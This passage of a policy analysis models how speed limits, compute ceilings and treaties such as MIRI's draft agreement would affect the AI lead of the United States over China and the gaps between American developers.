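Now let the leader keep advancing at a reduced speed ν. The leader's progress widens the gap, while the follower's research and diffusion narrow it:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

The gap moves towards the level at which these balance, which is

G* = (ν − a)/δ.

The distance from that level shrinks by the same percentage every month, as before. If the leader in the example slows to 0.5 points a month and the follower has no speed limit, the gap falls towards (0.5 − 0.25)/0.10 = 2.5 points. It is 4.8 points after one year and 3.2 after two, and it never closes.

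The follower also slows, from 1.25 points a month towards 0.5, because it has less and less to copy. *America First*, a newsletter essay by mtslive, argues informally that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American companies may slow both countries without a treaty. mtslive also imagines that the Americans could keep their lead, and calls the whole idea speculation. In Gan's model the leader stays ahead, but by only a quarter of the former gap. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 16.1 months to 6.9, so the leader has much less room to stop completely if it later needs to.

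In an earlier example, a leader five points ahead slowed from 15 points a year to 5, and a follower still gaining 15 drew level after six months. The equation gives a different result if four-fifths of the follower's initial speed comes from diffusion. The follower's own research then adds only 3 points a year, less than the leader's 5, so the follower never draws level and the gap settles at about 0.8 points.

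A leader that advances more slowly than the follower's own research eventually loses its lead, unless it first reaches a final level of capability that ends the race, if there is one. In the ten-point example, a leader advancing at 0.1 points a month loses its lead after 20 months. A leader that exactly matches the follower's own research, at 0.25 points a month, stays ahead, but by less than one point after two years.

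### One speed limit for both developers

Gan considers an agreement under which both countries stop, which keeps the gap fixed, but does not consider a shared speed limit above zero. We can infer from the same equations that if every developer must stay at or below a speed r, the follower moves at r or at its natural speed a + δG, whichever is lower.

If both developers are limited to 0.5 points a month, the follower in the example advances at 0.5 even though it could reach 1.25. The gap stays at 10 points, but the calendar lag grows from 8 months to 20. The leader moves at the same speed as in the frontier-only case but keeps a gap four times as large, because the limit also slows the follower.

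| Rule | Gap after two years | Gap in the long run | Calendar lag in the long run | Catch-up time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, both at 1.25 points a month | 10 | 10 | 8 months | 16.1 months |
| Common ceiling at the leader's present level | none | none | none | none |
| Limit of 0.5 on the leader only | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5 months | 6.9 months |
| Limit of 0.5 on both | 10 | 10 | 20 months | 16.1 months |
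| Freeze in place | 10 | 10 | keeps growing | 16.1 months |

The catch-up times assume that the follower moves at its natural speed once the leader stops. If the follower kept to the limit of 0.5, it would need about 22 months.

A limit above the follower's natural speed lets the gap widen, but with diffusion the widening eventually stops. Suppose automated research would let the leader gain 2 points a month. Without a limit, the gap would widen from 10 points towards 17.5. A uniform limit of 1.5 points a month would slow only the leader, and the gap would level off near 12.5 points, where the extra diffusion brings the follower up to the leader's speed. Only a limit of 1.25 or lower would hold the gap at 10. A uniform limit can therefore preserve a gap or let it widen, but it never narrows one.

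This holds only if the limit covers all progress, including what the follower copies. Suppose regulators limit each developer's own research to 0.5 points a month but cannot control diffusion. The follower's own research adds only 0.25 points a month, so the limit doesn't slow it, and the follower can keep copying as before. The gap falls towards 2.5 points, exactly as it would under a frontier-only limit. A rule that applies equally to everyone's training runs could have this effect if the follower gets most of its progress from distillation or stolen algorithms, which may take little compute.

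### Fitting the model to the United States and China

In the full version of the model, speeds change over time. Gan measures capability on an index from 0 to 1. It starts at the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends at top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Computing power doubles every six months. Research speed doubles when computing power quadruples, so growth in computing alone doubles research speed every year. Better models also speed up research, by a factor of ten from the first milestone to the second. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to move between them, and spends about 15 of those months on the first half of the index.

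Gan sets the follower six months behind and assumes that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped at the Automated Coder milestone. Both figures are based on the AI Futures Project's estimates for the United States and China, and six months is the middle of the project's range for the lead. For the model to match these figures, diffusion must close 10.6% of the gap each month and account for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

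Diffusion's share of the follower's progress depends heavily on the assumed lag. In the simpler constant-speed version, a 12-month catch-up time implies that diffusion supplies 94% of that progress if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. With the lag fixed at six months, Gan finds that the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 9.1 if diffusion's initial share is 61%, to 7.6 if it is 41%, and to 6 if the follower learns nothing from the leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no diffusion would need 4.4 months. That is less than its lag because it would have more computing power than the leader had when the leader made the same progress.

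A leader facing the fitted follower can slow down a lot and stay ahead. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader normally uses half its computing power for capability research, but about 0.86% would be enough to match the follower's own research, because speed falls only with the square root of computing power. If the leader used 0.5% for capability research and a quarter for safety research, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project's compute rule would leave 5% for capability research, which is well above the minimum, although Gan also considers the risk from a follower that gets close when ranking domestic rules.

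*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, uses the one-year estimate as a deadline, so that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. This simplifies the model by leaving out the rival. When the rival is included, the slowest leader that still finishes first takes 46.9 months, almost 29 months longer than at full speed. By then it has used up its entire lead, whereas a leader that meets the deadline still has a margin over the rival.

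Losing the lead may also be temporary. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower carries on. The follower passes it after 12 months, but the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy and has to rely on its own much slower research, while the leader restarts with three more years' worth of chips. By the same reasoning, if two developers are level at a common ceiling, the one with more chips or better researchers may pull ahead again when the ceiling is lifted.

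This result assumes that the leader's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change the incentive to invest. AI Impacts points out that progress brings in revenue, investment and staff, and that a developer learns from each large training run how to do the next one. A leader that stopped for three years would miss much of this, so it might restart more slowly than in the simulation.

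Growing computing power also means that a freeze preserves the gap but shortens the time needed to close it. After both countries stop for a year, the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up instead of 12, because it would have more chips. Gan's agreement game depends on this shortening of the catch-up time.

### Holding back the follower

Governments can also protect a lead by slowing the follower, for example with export controls on chips or better protection for algorithms. Gan calculates how small cuts in each source of the follower's progress affect the catch-up time, with the gap held constant. A 1% cut in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time by about 1% of the calendar lag. A 1% cut in diffusion lengthens it by about 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. Together the two effects equal about 1% of the catch-up time, because cutting both sources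 by 1% slows all of the follower's progress by 1%.

When the catch-up time is exactly twice the lag, a cut in diffusion and an equal percentage cut in the follower's own research delay catch-up equally. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. The cut in diffusion adds more time if the follower depends more on diffusion than in this case, and the cut in its own research adds more if it depends less.

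Gan also simulates larger cuts in the full model. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. These figures don't show that protecting algorithms is a better policy than restricting chips, because the cuts differ in size and Gan doesn't estimate their costs or whether governments could achieve them.

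Cutting diffusion before the leader stops should delay catch-up more than these results imply, because the gap then has time to grow. In the ten-point example, halving diffusion when the leader stops raises the catch-up time from 16 months to 22. If the cut comes two years earlier, while the leader is still at full speed, the follower is 17 points behind when the leader stops and needs about 30 months to catch up.

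The value of such measures depends on the kind of limit. Under a common ceiling, halving diffusion only delays the follower's arrival. Under the frontier-only limit of 0.5 points a month, halving diffusion doubles the long-run gap from 2.5 points to 5. Under the uniform limit of 0.5, it doesn't change the gap, because the limit already keeps the follower below its natural speed. But if the follower later breaks the limit, catching up takes longer. These comparisons are again inferences from Gan's equations.

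### The evidence behind the numbers

The two targets are judgments by the AI Futures Project, though there is some evidence for the six-month lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Edwards and Emberson made a different comparison, but the four-month lag they found for open-weight models suggests a similar range.

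The 12-month catch-up time is harder to check, because no leader has stopped. The closest thing to a test is the year after GPT-4's release, when the best available model barely improved and the strongest followers drew level. But it is unclear how far behind they were at the start, so we can't tell from that year whether catching up took about as long as the initial lag or twice as long.

Gan says explicitly that the 81% share is implied by the model, not measured. It is the value that makes a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, so if the AI Futures Project is wrong about either, the share is wrong too. The follower in the fitted model is also surprisingly weak on its own, with research worth what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. That is hard to reconcile with the record of Chinese laboratories, which, as mtslive notes, pioneered several techniques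 that American companies now use.

Some evidence supports a low figure. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI points out that many of the most notable innovations came from the companies with the most computing power, and doubts that laboratories with less would find new methods faster. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Anthropic has accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and other Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But Anthropic is a competitor, and even millions of copied exchanges would not show how much of a model's ability came from them.

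The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have oversold distillation. It says that outputs from frontier models give a new model a useful start in reasoning, but that distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress and losing it would not do great harm. This does not refute the 81%, because what Gan calls diffusion also includes knowledge of algorithms. But if the follower could do without the leader's help in general, its catch-up time would be closer to six months than to twelve.

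A lower diffusion share would matter most for a frontier-only limit. Suppose the follower in the ten-point example still gains 1.25 points a month, but only 40% of that comes from diffusion. Its own research then adds 0.75 points a month. If the leader slows to 0.5, the follower overtakes it after 22 months instead of settling 2.5 points behind. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in about 10 months instead of 16. Under a uniform limit of 0.5 that covers all progress, the gap stays at 10 points whatever the diffusion share. So a leader that doesn't know how much its rival depends on it takes a larger risk with a frontier-only limit than with a uniform one.

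Data from model rankings fit the form of Gan's equation but don't settle the cause. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used ratings from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). For 12 developers with enough releases, they compared how far each was behind its best rival in a skill, such as coding or mathematics, with how much its next model improved. A gap that was 10 rating points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. Gan's diffusion term would produce this pattern. But Raman and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause, and their own theory explains catching up by diminishing returns, which make improvement easier in skills where a developer is weak. If that is the reason, a leader that stopped would not remove the source of its follower's progress.

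Their results also show that developers drew closer overall between 2024 and 2026, but that some kept the same strengths and weaknesses. Axios described Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as performing near the frontier, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found it significantly behind the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. A follower can therefore have a short catch-up time in general ability and a long one in a particular skill. If a ceiling is meant to keep AI from carrying out serious cyberattacks, the lag in cyber skills is what matters, and a general index could make the leader's margin look smaller than it is.

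## MIRI's draft treaty: one compute limit for every developer

A common ceiling lets a follower catch up with the leader if the ceiling is above them both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a ceiling far below the models that leading companies already run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the full text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025 and have since revised it. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe, which they think could take decades.

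The same limit would apply to all new training, but developers could keep the models they already have. The limit would therefore work more like a freeze in place, as would other ceilings below today's frontier.

### What the draft limits

The central limits apply to training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
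| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the treaty | Ban |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training would make AI dangerous. A pause at a much higher level, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, depends more on knowing where the danger begins.

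For a run in the middle band, the developer has to show its code and training data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be at a declared site. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, while inspectors checked that the chips were running existing models and not training large new ones. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size or smaller would be of little use for a training run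 that the treaty bans.

The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would produce better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

An Executive Council governs the treaty and at first consists only of the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

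### Models that already exceed the limit

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty does not require anyone to delete them. Developers can't recall the open-weight ones, and the draft is meant to preserve services such as the existing versions of ChatGPT. The treaty also doesn't require owners of closed models to share them, so a country that did not train one gains access only if the owner agrees.

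Suppose the leader's best model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a trailing company's took 2.5 × 10²⁵, and a newcomer has no model yet. Under the draft treaty, the first two companies keep their models, and the leader's still has 20 times the training compute of the trailing company's. The newcomer can train with at most 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of what the leader used. If the treaty instead required companies to retire every model above the limit, all three could train new models with the same amount of compute, and the leader would lose its advantage in training compute.

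The newcomer would probably do better to download an open-weight model. Edwards and Emberson found an 8-point gap between the best open and closed models. If the treaty froze that gap, anyone with enough chips to run the best open model could get within 8 points of the frontier immediately, but hardly anyone could get closer. Keeping old models would therefore preserve the incumbents' advantage over newcomers, but open weights would limit its size.

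The exemption for old models also gives developers a reason to finish their largest training runs before the treaty takes effect, and long negotiations would give them time to do so. This point, like the estimate of the frozen gap, is an inference from the treaty's rules.

Both depend on governments continuing to consider the old models safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If a model could substantially automate AI research, they write, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. A treaty signed now would exempt stronger models than those they assessed. If governments restricted the use of the strongest models, the leading companies would lose much of the advantage that the draft lets them keep.

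### Why a compute limit needs a limit on research

Capability rises under a fixed compute limit because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability at the level 10²⁴ FLOP could reach at the start, regulators would have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. They would have to cut the 16-chip limit in the same proportion, to less than one H100 after three years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

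Some discoveries also bring much more than a year's average progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A discovery like that could undermine the treaty with little warning.

A cap on compute might slow research by itself, since researchers need chips for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) investigates how large this effect would be. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, listed 36 innovations used in the prominent open-weight models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Working from the original papers where he could, he added up the compute used in each innovation's experiments and recorded the speed of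 the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps.

About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A similar share would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. That is 1/250 of the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. Under the treaty's compute rules alone, researchers could do work of that size without telling anyone.

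Nine of the innovations took almost no compute to develop, because they were faster ways to do the same calculations. But some of them needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

The study probably understates how much a cap would slow research, because published papers usually leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at larger scale. But researchers with fewer chips would adapt by running smaller experiments and giving up on bad ideas sooner. Barnett counts every innovation equally, so half of the list may represent much more or much less than half of the progress. The list also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and all improvements in the later stages of training.

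Research may depend more on compute in future. The compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. If that continues, the median for the remaining innovations will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A cap at that level could then slow research considerably, but only if it covered all of a project's experiments together, whereas MIRI's draft limits each training run separately.

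Barnett concludes that compute caps need support from other measures, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries. Epoch AI, however, observes that many notable innovations came from the companies with the most computing power, which seems to suggest that discovering better algorithms takes a lot of compute. Both findings could hold if those companies made their discoveries in small experiments, perhaps because they also employed many of the best researchers. In that case, a follower with enough good researchers could improve its methods under a compute cap.

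The restrictions on research also help preserve the leader's advantage. If methods kept improving threefold a year and the limit stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP, a permitted run would match GPT-4's original training run after about 2.8 years and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 5.7 years. Every developer could then build a model as good as the leader's old one, although the leader might stay ahead by using some of the new methods to improve that model. If the ban on research works, or if regulators lower the limit as fast as methods improve, the followers never match the leader's old model.

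### How the limits can change

The treaty's technical body would test models from the monitored band to find out what a given amount of compute can now achieve. Its head could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it would also let either the United States or China block a lower limit. This matters if research continues in secret or if the rules miss some of it, because the two countries might then have to agree on a large cut every year. The country with the weaker old models would have a reason to refuse, because under a constant limit better methods would let its new models catch up with its rival's old ones, while a falling limit would keep it behind.

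In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard limits on the compute used to train AI systems, to keep them from becoming too powerful, and on the compute used to run them, to keep them from operating too quickly. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would enforce these limits through laws and through security features built into AI chips, like those in modern phones. National rules could come first and international agreements later.

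MIRI's draft does little to stop a company with more chips from running its old models faster and for more customers. A speed limit on each AI system would reduce this advantage. The company could no longer run any one system faster than its rivals could, but it could still run more systems at once. Only a limit on each developer's total speed across all its systems would remove that advantage too.

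### Who gains and who loses

The leading companies would keep their best models and their customers, but they could no longer use their chips to build better models. By the draft's figures, about 1,600 H100s could complete the largest permitted run in a week. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had over a thousand times as many at the end of 2025. Nearly all of those chips would be useful only for serving customers and other permitted work. Secret training methods would also lose value, because a company would presumably have to disclose a method to get it onto the approved list.

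Trailing companies' existing models would still be behind the leaders' models, but the gap would stop growing. Their new training would face the same limit as the leaders', so their shortage of chips would hardly matter. Developers of open-weight models could not train larger successors, and their users could make only limited changes to the existing models. But these developers would also benefit, because the closed models they compete with would stop improving.

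Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would still have the better models at first, but it would lose the ability to extend its lead, along with much of its influence over China's supply of chips. The treaty would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members, which would be hard to reconcile with current American export controls. Sales of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the consent of both governments, so Washington could keep withholding the most advanced machines.

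China would gain an equal vote, easier access to chips and protection against a widening gap. In return, it would give up the chance to overtake the United States. Its chip industry might also remain behind, because the restricted research includes advances in making AI chips. That would depend largely on whether regulators treated a Chinese company's attempt to match existing foreign technology as an advance.

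Other members could buy chips but would have no vote. They could suggest amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them. States outside the treaty would struggle to buy chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them. A state leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

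Scher and colleagues base these harsh terms on their estimates of how long it takes to catch up. They think an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty limits training equally but lets the two powers keep unequal numbers of chips, so their chances of a breakout would differ. At the efficiency assumed in the draft, 100,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, and all of OpenAI's estimated capacity could do it in less than four days. Real training runs would be slower, but there could still be little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might make a breakout take a decade or more, but decided that existing AI services were too valuable to give up. They also mention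 switches that would let each country shut down the other's clusters, and the council could limit the production of new chips.

### Why the two leading powers might sign

Scher and colleagues do not expect the treaty to be adopted soon. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would want it, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them. To make agreement easier, the draft gives both powers a veto and their own means of checking compliance. It also lets them keep the benefits of existing AI. Governments could begin with smaller steps, such as sharing information about large training runs.

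Carlsmith's case for mutual restraint depends on whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to cooperate. AI development could be a stag hunt if racing is dangerous enough.

What counts as "dangerous enough" depends on how much a country values the shared world under the treaty. Suppose it values extinction at 0 and a world it leads at 1. If racing carries a 10% risk of extinction and a mutual halt removes that risk, a country that races secretly and wins after its rival has halted gets an expected value of 0.9. It will prefer to comply only if it values the shared world at more than 0.9, almost as much as a world it leads. In Carlsmith's example, the risk is 50% for racing and 10% for mutual restraint.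 Racing is then worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared world, so the country will prefer to comply if it values the shared world at more than about 0.56.

Signing is an easier decision than complying, because without a treaty both countries race and either may lose. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning and values a world led by its rival at 0.2, on a scale where winning is 1 and extinction is 0. With a 10% risk of extinction, the race is worth 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.68. The leader would sign if it valued a shared world at more than that, but it would still be tempted to cheat if it valued the shared world at less than 0.9. The follower, with the same values and a 30% chance of winning, would sign if it valued a shared world at more than about 0.40.

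Judging by these invented numbers, the follower would accept the treaty more readily than the leader. A 10% risk might persuade a leader to sign, but the treaty would still need strict verification. A leader that felt sure of winning would probably refuse.

### Power over everyone else

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports preparing the means to restrain AI development. But he worries that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. Collective restraint requires someone with the authority to enforce it, unlike one developer's decision to slow down. He doubts that an international body with a government's monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it made AI much safer. He also fears that restraint could give authoritarian regimes an advantage.

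MIRI's draft gives him reason to worry on both counts. China would share control of the treaty with the United States, and the two governments together could block any monitored training run in a member state. Members would track researchers' employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for eventually lifting the limits. If that became the only project allowed to go further, whoever controlled it would have a larger lead than any company has today.

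Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would have unmatched power. They suggest that narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency could limit abuse of the treaty. Their comparison is persuasive if a single developer is likely to get far ahead. It is weaker if several developers would reach similar capabilities at about the same time, since the treaty might then replace those competing centres of power with two governments acting together.

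The draft also does little to restrain those two governments. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, which other members could not do. The rest of the world would have to rely on whistleblowers, foreign intelligence services and routine monitoring of declared sites to catch either country cheating.

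## Proposals to slow American developers by common rules

MIRI's treaty would need China's signature, but the US government could slow American companies on its own. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to do so: a complete stop to training, fixed shares of compute for customers and safety research, a minimum age for the models that help with AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. The project would start with the complete stop, which is the easiest to enforce, and work towards the risk ceiling, which it thinks would be best if a government could administer it well.

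The project says little about how these rules would affect the gaps between American companies, so those effects are inferred here. It says more about China, which none of the rules would bind.

### Why companies want a common rule

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single laboratory from slowing down.

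*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this pressure as a race among three identical American companies from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. One will win a commercial prize worth half of everything at stake, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes account of only a third of the danger its speed adds.

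The three companies, when racing, spend half their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they instead set a common share of compute for capability research to maximise their joint payoff, they would choose 0.06%, finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk.

The size of this difference depends on the model's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, and the model leaves out the revenue they earn from customers during the race. The basic incentive is easier to believe. Under a common rule, three equal companies stay equal, so slowing down doesn't reduce any company's chance of winning. A company that slows alone does reduce its chance, and its rivals may slow only a little or even speed up.

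Companies may disagree about which common rule to adopt, because a leader would prefer one that preserves the gap and a follower would prefer one that closes it.

### All compute to customers

If companies had to use all their compute to serve outside customers, they couldn't train new models, and gaps in model quality would stay roughly the same. Gaps in money and chips could still grow. OpenAI, with about a billion users, could probably sell most of its capacity. A company with few customers would have to pay for idle chips, and a start-up without a finished model would have nothing to sell. The longer the pause in training lasted, the more the popular companies could spend on new chips, and the larger their advantage would be when training resumed.

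*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported a related worry among critics that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate the power of the leading laboratories just as many others were trying to catch up. That is a real danger if the rule also stops those others. If it stops only the largest companies, smaller American ones can keep training until they catch up. The risk therefore depends largely on which companies the government counts as "frontier" developers.

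### Fixed shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use 70% of their compute for customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for making models more capable. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data, because otherwise the compute reserved for customers could end up helping with research.

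Suppose one company has four times as much compute as another, and both cut capability research from 50% to 5% of their compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, each company slows by a factor of about 3.2, and the larger one remains twice as fast. If they used to gain 15 and 7.5 index points a year, they now gain about 4.7 and 2.4. The gap still widens, but by about 2.4 points a year instead of 7.5.

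The published research could help the smaller company more than the larger one. The AI Futures Project wants publication because it doubts that regulators could tell safety research from capability research. If a company used its safety share to improve its models, it would be using its own compute to produce results that its competitors would also get. Honest safety work would still produce some useful discoveries, and the project assumes that they would be worth as much as another 5% of compute used for capability research.

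If the larger company has 4 units of compute and the smaller has 1, their private capability research uses 0.2 and 0.05 units. The useful part of their published research is worth another 0.25 units in total. If both companies could use all of it, they would have the equivalent of 0.45 and 0.30 units. The larger company's advantage in research would fall from 4:1 to 1.5:1, and its advantage in speed from 2:1 to about 1.2:1. The real effect would be smaller, because companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals how a model is built.

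Gan considers the extreme case in which American companies publish every capability finding immediately. In Gan's model, no company can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But the model leaves out that foreign rivals could read the findings too. For a similar reason, the AI Futures Project is wary of publishing all American research without an international deal.

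A minimum share for safety does little by itself to slow companies. When Gan requires 25% for safety and lets the companies choose how to use the rest, they put all of the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, far above the 4% they could reach with the same safety share and a common limit on research. In the AI Futures proposal, the 70% share for customers prevents companies from putting everything left over from safety into capability research.

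### Older models for AI research

As AI does more of the work of AI research, the company with the best model also gets the best research tool. Under the AI Futures Project's age rule, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

Suppose the leader is at 160 points, the follower is at 155, and both have been gaining 15 points a year, or about 11 points in nine months. Under the rule, the leader may use its model from nine months ago, at about 149, while the follower's model of the same age is at about 144. But if the leader sells access to its older model, the follower can use it too, and both companies have equally good tools. Without the rule, the leader could use its newest model privately for months before its rivals could buy access to it.

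The age rule may therefore help trailing companies if the leader rents out its older models and lets customers use them for AI research. This is more likely if companies release models to the public before using them for their own research, as the AI Futures Project expects they usually would. A leader could protect its advantage by withdrawing older models or keeping its best ones private, but it would lose revenue.

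The rule has the largest effect if AI is about to speed up research dramatically. The project thinks people who doubt this will happen could accept the rule, since they would expect it to affect them little. Compared with fixed shares, the rule allows faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a shorter wait. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much-improved frontier model to build its successor, with a regulator able to extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day wait, only for models that advance the frontier. At 15 points a year, a 90-day wait would hold a company's research tools back by about 4 points and a 14-day wait by about half a point.

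A law that copied the scope of Anthropic's trial would be a frontier-only rate limit. A follower whose new model only matched the leader's could use it immediately, and so gain up to three months on the leader with each generation. The follower could gain more if the law let it rent the leader's newest model for research while the leader had to wait to use it.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

Under the risk ceiling, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, with the same weights for every company, and set a maximum risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, full-speed development from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI carries a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover. The project thinks a good version of the rule could cut this to around 40% while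 keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this would mean an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

Stronger models are generally more dangerous, so the ceiling would tend to slow the leader first and let trailing companies narrow the gap. But a company with better safety methods could advance faster at the same level of risk. If the leader also had the best safety methods, it might keep or even extend its lead.

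The assessors' judgment would therefore help decide who stays ahead. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to hold back a company it disliked. As the AI Futures Project points out, this would be harder with fixed shares of compute, because auditors can check the shares and they are the same for every company.

### What Chinese companies would do

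The AI Futures Project hopes that China might adopt similar rules voluntarily. If it doesn't, the project thinks American rules could gain at most a year or so of extra time, because it estimates that China would need about that long to catch up if American companies stopped and left it with less to copy.

In Gan's model of three American companies, if the companies may delay top-expert-dominating AI by at most 12 months, the best common research share is 7.7%, and the risk of catastrophe is 47%. Without the time limit, the risk is 6%.

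*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, supports the view that the United States has some room to slow down. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. The larger figure draws on an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation recovers half of it. ChinaTalk adds that followers save money by waiting, because training data and practice tasks for models become much cheaper a few months after the leaders first buy them.

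ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a large cut in compute reduces progress less than one might expect.

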